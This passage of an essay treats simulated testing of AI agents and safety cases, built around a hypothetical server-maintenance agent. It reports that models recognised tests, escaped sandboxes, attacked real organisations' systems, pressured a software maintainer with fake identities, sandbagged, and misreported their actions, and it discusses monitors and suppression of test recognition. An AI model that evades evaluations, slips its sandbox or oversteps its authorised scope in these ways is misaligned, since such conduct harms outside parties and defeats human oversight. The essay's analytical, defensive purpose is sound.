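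The essay also distinguishes evaluation awareness from deployment awareness, the ability to recognise real use. If testers block the internet in tests but not in deployment, a model can't learn much from the block, but it can infer from a working connection that it is being deployed. The selective agent needs to confidently identify only some live tasks as real, and can treat everything else as a possible test.

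The argument applies less to the maintenance company's main worry. An agent that misreads a folder name doesn't first estimate how much the folder would cost to fake, and the company can test for this error cheaply on a copy of a server. The essay accepts that tests catch such ordinary failures. It also acknowledges that nobody has proved its central conjecture, that the cost of a convincing test rises with the importance of the task. But a clean record from cheap scenarios, however many there are, gives little support to a safety claim that covers deliberate misbehaviour.

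### Real work and suppressed signals

The obvious way to make tests harder to recognise is to build them from real work. A company can use its own research archive, which an outsider would have to invent. A company that maintains servers could copy a customer's server, with its years of clutter, and give an agent a task that an engineer completed last week.

Testers still have to cut the copy off from the outside world, or the test could do real damage. The agent may notice that no new customer orders arrive, or that a message in the archive already describes the finished repair. Removing such signs is manageable for a disk cleanup but much harder for a project that involves hundreds of people.

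Even perfect copies would leave a problem of numbers. Suppose an agent can't distinguish tests from real tasks and misbehaves at random with a small probability in each. If the company runs N tests for every real task, the chance that the first misbehaviour happens in a test is:

N / (N + 1)

The chance that a given task is a test is 91% with ten tests for every real task, and about 1% with one test for every hundred real tasks. A company that runs 50,000 tasks a day would probably choose a ratio closer to the second, and would also depend on monitoring live tasks.

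A less promising approach is to add deliberate flaws to deployment, so that a flaw no longer indicates a test. Nobody would want a maintenance agent to receive false information about which volumes are backed up, so the added flaws would be limited to unimportant details. Once the agent learned this, it could still recognise a test by flaws in the important details.

Another approach is to leave the test as it is and suppress the model's recognition of it. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Other researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that suppressing internal signs of recognition changes behaviour relevant to safety.

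For the maintenance agent, the company would run the 10,000 tasks again with these signs suppressed. If deletions appeared, either the first clean record was unreliable or the adjustment had damaged the agent's judgement. The company could check for such damage by making adjustments of the same size that are unrelated to tests. If no deletions appeared, the evidence would be more reassuring but still incomplete, because the model might represent tests in ways the researchers had not found. Hua's team knew what difference to look for because it had trained that difference into the model.

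The essay on the cost of tests also objects that if researchers could reliably read what a model is thinking, they could check its goals directly and would not need the test. This objection seems too strong. Detecting whether a model thinks it is being tested is a narrower task than detecting a harmful goal, and researchers can produce thousands of labelled examples for it. A method too crude to detect harmful goals might still make a behavioural test more informative. However, it needs access to the model's internals, which customers and outside auditors usually lack.

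### Three sandboxes and the open internet

The other premise, that the test is closed off from the outside world, failed publicly in the summer of 2026. In three sets of tests of hacking ability, models acted against real people or organisations.

| Tester | Internet access | What the models took their surroundings to be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but the models got round the block | An evaluation they had to solve |
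| Anthropic | Open by mistake | Mostly a simulation, as the testers had told them |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | Unclear |

OpenAI's models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments.

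The models seem to have recognised that they were being tested. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Recognising the test did not protect real systems, because the models attacked those systems to do well in it. OpenAI had asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune notes, so their analysis can't establish how often models had crossed such boundaries before.

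The disclosure led Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the environment.

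The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs and attacked anyway. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It published harmful code that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into its target, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

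Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That description fits the research model and partly fits Mythos 5, but Opus 4.7 continued after it had recognised the truth. Anthropic warns against reading too much into a comparison of three isolated cases. It later searched more widely and found the same incidents and a fourth, but no others as serious.

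Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Claude may never have come across a working connection in most of the runs, so this is not the rate at which it attacks real systems when it can reach them.

Mythos 5 is also a counterexample to the claim that capable models can already tell a simulation from the real world. It mistook the real world for a simulation, the reverse of the mistake that usually worries testers. A model that learns to treat suspicious surroundings as harmless may do damage when they are real. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database reported making a similar wrong guess.

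### The Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models across two simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

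Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

No agent escaped from the sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems, but there was no barrier between the agents and everyone else's systems. The instructions didn't forbid what the agents did, and in some runs a faulty task description led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

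AISI can't yet say when the agents understood they were acting on real people, or how far they believed the whole scenario was fictional. The incident therefore shows that models will do such things in these conditions, but not whether they would do them knowing that the people were real.

### Why 29.2% and 6.3% are not live failure rates

In September, AISI studied similar behaviour in full simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, getting malicious code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed parts of the local environment.

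Comparing these figures with July's does not establish that the simulation exaggerates the danger. Only Sol took part in both tests, and 1 of its 35 runs in July (2.9%) included an unsanctioned action, which is about half the September rate of 6.3%. But the July figure counts any unsanctioned action, while the September figure counts completed attacks, and no model completed one in July. Even if the tests had been identical, the difference could be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for one run in 35 extends from 0.07% to 15%.

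The July and September tests differed considerably. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the agents in September received a summary of earlier failed attempts, and a simulated reviewer could approve their code. In July, the maintainer was a real person with reasons to be suspicious. When Astra asked for permission, an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. The July runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, but those nine runs therefore provide less information than nine independent decisions would.

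Like the blackmail rate, the September figures apply only to a situation the testers staged. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought nobody would be harmed. AISI concludes only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

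Within the simulation, the comparison between models is more useful, though it doesn't separate willingness to attack from ability. Sol may have tried and failed where Astra succeeded. This could also help explain why OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, while AISI found that Astra completed more attacks. The two organisations used different scenarios, and neither result refutes the other.

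### Evidence that a sandbox is closed

To claim that something cannot happen, such as a sandboxed agent affecting anything outside the sandbox, testers need a barrier that prevents it and evidence that the barrier works. Anthropic's testers relied on a shared belief that internet access was off, and told the models it was off. OpenAI's testers had a real barrier, but the models they put behind it could get past it.

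A history without escapes is poor evidence that a sandbox is secure if the earlier agents were less capable or never tried to get out. AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Testers also can't infer from an absence of complaints that a sandbox was closed. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, and in AISI's case a general security alarm, not a monitor designed for the test, raised the alert.

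A test can also go wrong with the internet turned off. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no internet access, in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error gave the models more access inside the network than AISI had intended. The error put nobody outside at risk, but it changed what the result supports, because the models began from a position that an outside attacker would first have to gain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had no defenders on duty, no real users and no legacy clutter.

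Information can also leak into a test environment. In April, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the Institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. An agent that knows it is running on a government testing body's computers can infer that it is probably being tested, even without subtler clues.

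Testers therefore face a conflict between the two premises. Tighter isolation protects outsiders but removes the live connections that make a test realistic, which may make the test easier to recognise. Anthropic wants testers to discuss how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. AISI now intends to require a reason for every grant of access, control connections in finer detail, and monitor tests as they run.

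For the maintenance company, the evidence would have to come from the sandbox itself. Before the first run, engineers who didn't build the sandbox should try every connection they can find, using the agent's permissions and starting from where it will run. During the runs, a separate system should record any outbound traffic and be able to block it. The engineers should repeat their checks whenever the agent or the sandbox changes, since a newer model may get past a barrier that contained last year's. Until the company has this evidence, it should treat the test as a deployment and give the agent only the access it would allow on a live server.

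## Assembling simulated evidence into a safety case

After a company has checked its sandbox, paired some simulated tasks with real ones and estimated a failure rate, it still has to explain why these findings together justify a release. Engineers in some safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

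The claim at the top of a safety case specifies the system, the harm and the conditions of use. The evidence at the bottom includes items such as test results, inspections and maintenance records. The argument connects the two, usually by splitting the claim into smaller claims until each can be checked directly against the evidence. The case also lists its assumptions, which are claims made without evidence, for example that customers will keep paying for backups.

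Simulated results enter as evidence, and the argument has to explain why they should also hold on live servers.

### A case for the maintenance agent

Suppose the company claims that its agent is acceptably safe to run on customers' servers for the next six months. It splits this into three smaller claims:

- The agent will make unauthorised deletions in at most 0.03% of live tasks.
- Engineers can restore any deleted data within an hour.
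- Customers accept up to 15 restorations a day across the whole service.

Restoration drills can support the claim about backups, and signed contracts can support the claim about what customers accept. The claim about the failure rate rests on the 10,000 clean runs, with the rule of three supplying the 0.03%. It also needs five premises:

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
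|---|---|---|
| Coverage: the simulated tasks cover the real ones, in similar proportions | A comparison with recent maintenance records that the simulator's programmers had not seen | One live task in 20 involves a type of database missing from the simulator |
| Response: the simulated servers respond as real ones would | The same commands, including rare and destructive ones, give the same results on disposable copies of real servers | A deletion destroys live data on a copy but not in the simulator |
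| Behaviour: the agent acts alike in both settings | It takes the same precautions equally often in simulated tasks and in supervised live ones | It checks a volume before deleting it in 99% of simulated tasks but only 80% of comparable live ones |
| Detection: the company notices unauthorised deletions | A comparison of all files before and after each run, tried out on planted deletions of several kinds | The log scanner misses files that the agent has overwritten with empty ones |
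| Identity: the company releases the system it tested | A record of the model version, instructions, tools and permissions, which engineers check at installation | The supplier replaces the model a week after the test |

The argument depends on all five premises. If the engineers are 90% confident in each premise, and the premises are independent, they can be only 59% confident that all of them hold. To be 90% confident in the whole set, they would need to be about 98% confident in each. The agent may still be safe if a premise is false, but this argument would give the company no reason to think so.

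Detection is harder because the agent can affect the evidence. Singh and colleagues include attacks on the test apparatus and its records among the threats to a sandbox. A maintenance agent could do the same damage without intending to deceive. It might delete old logs to free space on a full disk, and those logs may include the record of what else it deleted. The company can prevent this by writing the logs to storage that the agent can't alter. OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage for the transcripts of agents in training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

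Adding a red-team exercise and a second simulator would strengthen the company's case only if the new tests could reveal something the old one missed. Kaur points out that if a model uses one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the tests together can reveal no more about its safety than that strategy does. So if the agent recognises all three tests, three clean records are hardly better evidence than one.

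### Narrowing the claim

When a premise is weak, the company can collect more evidence or claim less. Claiming less protects customers only if the company restricts the agent to what the claim covers. If the simulator lacks a certain type of database, for example, the company should exclude that type from the claim and block the agent's access to it.

If nobody has checked how the simulator handles staging volumes that also hold live data, the company can still claim that the agent rarely issues unauthorised delete commands, but not that live data will survive authorised ones. Even this narrower claim depends on the simulated replies being realistic.

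If the log scanner detects only delete commands, the claim has to exclude data that the agent loses in other ways, such as by overwriting files. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the claim has to expire at the next change. After all these reductions, it might read:

> Version 3 of the agent will issue unauthorised delete commands in at most 0.03% of tasks when it works on the two types of database tested and has no access to shared volumes. This claim applies until someone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions.

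This still assumes that the agent behaves alike in both settings. If the agent can recognise the simulated tasks, rewording the claim won't make the 0.03% figure reliable. The company could instead change the software so that every delete command moves the files to a store that the agent can't reach, where they stay for 30 days. It could then claim that nothing the agent deletes is lost within 30 days, and support that claim with tests of the store. But deleting a file would no longer free any space overall for those 30 days, and freeing space is a large part of the agent's job.

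### Arguments from inability and from behaviour

The case above is an argument from observed behaviour, because the agent can delete data but rarely does so wrongly. In an argument from inability, developers claim that a system could not cause the harm even if it tried and had human help.

The two arguments need different simulated tests. To learn how often the agent deletes the wrong files, testers should give it ordinary tasks and instructions, with the settings and safeguards customers will have. To learn whether it could break into an administrator's account, they should tell it to try, switch off the safeguards, give it good tools and a map of the network, and offer hints when it gets stuck. Developers call this elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the developer policies it compares include tests designed to elicit a model's full capabilities.

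Neither test can replace the other, because an agent that breaks into an account on request may never do so in ordinary work, and one that completes 10,000 ordinary tasks without a break-in may still be capable of it. Kaur argues more generally that when a harm is rare, testers are almost as likely to see no harm from a model that can cause it as from one that can't, however many prompts they use.

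A failed attempt is stronger evidence of inability when the testers are more skilled. Suppose the company initially puts the probability that its agent can break into the account at 50%. If the testers' methods would succeed with 90% of the agents that have this ability, a failure lowers the probability to about 9%. If the methods would succeed with only 10% of them, a failure lowers it only to about 47%. An inability argument therefore has to include evidence about the testers, such as their results with systems already known to have the ability.

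The inference from a failed attempt also depends on the model doing its best, so sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) would undermine it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging as an area where the company was still developing threat models and tests.

In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI judges risk by what a model cannot do in simulated tests. It considers passing three tests necessary for "High" hacking ability, so failing any of them is evidence that a model is below that level. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked this ability and applied the safeguards for High. OpenAI's 2025 framework required those safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment.

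The decision replaced the claim that the model can't mount serious attacks with the claim that the safeguards will stop them. The new claim needs its own evidence, and a network used to measure how well the model attacks provides very little of it.

### Testing the safety methods on a problem with a known answer

Sometimes nobody can check the outcome that matters. A reviewer may be unable to tell a very capable system's good plans from bad ones that look good, and testers can't safely wait to see whether a system causes a disaster when it gets the chance. Some safety researchers have proposed testing the developers' methods instead, on an analogous problem with a known answer. Aerospace engineers similarly test rocket parts in a pressure chamber instead of launching them.

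For the maintenance agent, one team could make ten copies and train five of them to delete unfamiliar files and leave the deletions out of their reports. A separate team, which knows only that five copies are faulty, would then try to identify those five using the company's monitors and tests. A random guess would have a 1 in 252 chance of picking the right five, so a correct answer would be good evidence that the methods can detect this fault.

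A similar test measures whether honesty carries over to questions whose answers the trainers can't check. Developers train a model to answer honestly on questions with answers that a schoolchild could check, then test it on ones that only specialists can check. If the model stays honest across many subjects and kinds of question, that is some reason to expect it to stay honest when even specialists can't check its answers.

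Both tests depend on the analogy. Faults that people plant may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training. If all the planted faults have simple triggers, a method that searches only for simple triggers will score well but miss faults without them. Testers can vary the faults and keep some secret from the methods' developers. They can't test the final step, from specialists' questions to questions nobody can mark. The analogy can therefore support the behaviour and detection premises, but it can't provide a failure rate.

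### What OpenAI asks of its training runs

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended safety cases to training. It proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

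Several of the guidelines correspond to premises in the maintenance agent's case. For the behaviour premise, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which the results block a run. For the detection premise, they should monitor runs live, with the ability to pause them automatically. Thezvi's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* also lists worst-case stress tests and backtesting, which means trying a method on past cases with known outcomes.

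The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. A developer whose training run satisfies all of them therefore still has no case for release. The blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the practice of enumerating risks. That worry seems justified, because addressing every listed risk provides no evidence about the unlisted ones.

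### What the EU asks of evaluations

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a 2025 Code of Practice, sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers have a strong incentive to sign because, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that those who adhere to it comply with the Act.

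Providers who sign agree to run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, carry out a full risk assessment before placing it on the market, and monitor it afterwards. In the full assessment, they identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and assess the model again.

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines external validity as evaluations being calibrated well enough for their results to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. Providers may demonstrate it by documenting the test environment, its diversity, and the ways it diverges from the real context.

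No quality standards existed for such evaluations when Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed four requirements for them: internal validity (accuracy within the test setting), external validity, reproducibility and portability. The Code's definition of rigour includes all of these except portability.

The definition improves on accepting a test score at face value, but the suggested evidence is weak. A provider could accurately document that its simulated network has no defenders or clutter without learning how much either would change the result. None of the glossary's examples for external validity compares simulated results with what a model did in real use, whereas the European vehicle rules call for checking how accurately virtual tools reproduce measured data. Such comparisons are harder for a general-purpose model, which has no single setting to compare against. Still, a provider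 could make them for the model's most common uses and for the dangerous actions that worry the provider most.

The chapter also covers models rather than complete AI systems, and its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Providers should consider the software around a model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. They can't foresee the maintenance company's permissions and backups in any detail, so the company can't adopt its supplier's assessment as its own safety case. Taking part in a regulatory sandbox wouldn't provide a safety case either. Singh and colleagues cite legal scholars who warn against treating participation as proof of safety.

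### Releasing in stages to validate the simulation

A company can also use a limited release to check its simulator's predictions. The maintenance company might start with 1% of its customers, require human approval for every deletion, and extend the agent's access only if live results match the predictions.

Unauthorised deletions are too rare to be a good choice for that comparison. Even at the highest rate in the claim, engineers would expect only one or two in the first 5,000 live tasks, so they should also compare more frequent events that can lead to a deletion. Suppose the simulator predicts that the agent will select the wrong volume and then correct itself in six of every 1,000 tasks. If the engineers count 150 such cases in 5,000 tasks instead of about 30, the simulator is badly wrong about something relevant, even though no customer has lost any data. The engineers should record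 the prediction before the release so that a match counts as validation.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff using a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. A safety case based on the old tests would have assumed that they covered the relevant kinds of failure. Before the model reached the public, limited use by staff showed that this assumption was false.

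By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review when a model moved from research to internal use, and another when it moved to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on alignment (the model's tendency to act as intended) and controls in the wider system as access grows. A false premise about the model's behaviour is therefore most dangerous at public release, when the sandbox no longer limits what the model can reach.

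None of this counts as validation unless monitoring works. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack to its improved monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built the improved system after the attack, so the replay resembles testing a model on the data used to tune it. A new incident in September provides better evidence. The monitors flagged a model's access to the live internet within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But one detected incident can't show how many others the monitors missed.

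Detecting a problem quickly matters as much as detecting it at all. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern arising. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. An alert half an hour later would have been too late to save the data, though it would have helped the company's engineers understand the loss and perhaps avoid another.

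Monitoring records can also be misleading about failure rates. When OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its models, it cautioned that they describe individual cases and are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs (The Standard, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, 2026).

Customers in the first stage may differ from those who come later, and human approval may hide how the agent would act alone. The company can deal with both problems by adding stages, but that doesn't help with a harm so severe that even the first case is a catastrophe. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance per task of starting a chain of deletions that wipes out every customer's data and backups. A trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing this, and would reveal it only by destroying the customers' data. After full release, at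 50,000 tasks a day, the company should expect the disaster within about three weeks.

The company can learn something from near misses, which the EU Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If several things must go wrong before the backups are lost, the engineers can count how often the first few happen. This won't work for a disaster that happens in one step, or for an agent that behaves well until it has enough access to do lasting damage. In those cases, the company needs a strong inability argument or a barrier, such as backups that no command from the agent can reach.

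### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Critics object that a safety case encourages people to start from the conclusion. The maintenance company wants to release its agent, so its engineers look for evidence that the agent is safe and may stop once the document seems complete. Reviewers then read a tidy argument that omits the tests nobody ran. The structure could make this worse, because five premises, each with a document attached, look thorough even if nobody tried to refute them.

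Defenders reply that people who want to release a product are biased with or without a safety case, and that writing out the premises gives opponents something specific to attack. A reviewer may not think to ask about shared volumes after reading only "10,000 clean runs", but can ask for a comparison with real servers if the case says that the simulated ones respond the same way. Whoever writes the case can also state in advance which findings would defeat each premise, as in the table above, and ask another team to look for them.

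OpenAI's guidelines include some of these protections, such as written dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a run has gone badly and explain why. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. In their performance reviews, the managers in charge of the run would also answer for the safety case and any incidents. However, all of these people work for the company that wants the model, and thezvi would also let the board and members of the technical staff stop a run.

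OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. This is evidence against the claim that developers always find a way to approve their own models. But the decision was relatively easy because the model did worse than its predecessor on the company's own tests. Confirmation bias is a greater danger when every test comes back clean, because the people writing the safety case then have no result prompting them to look further. The defenders' reply therefore seems right only where someone outside the release team has the time, access and authority to challenge the case. For the maintenance agent, that would mean giving an independent team the simulator, the logs and a disposable copy of a customer's server, and asking the team to try to make the agent delete live data.
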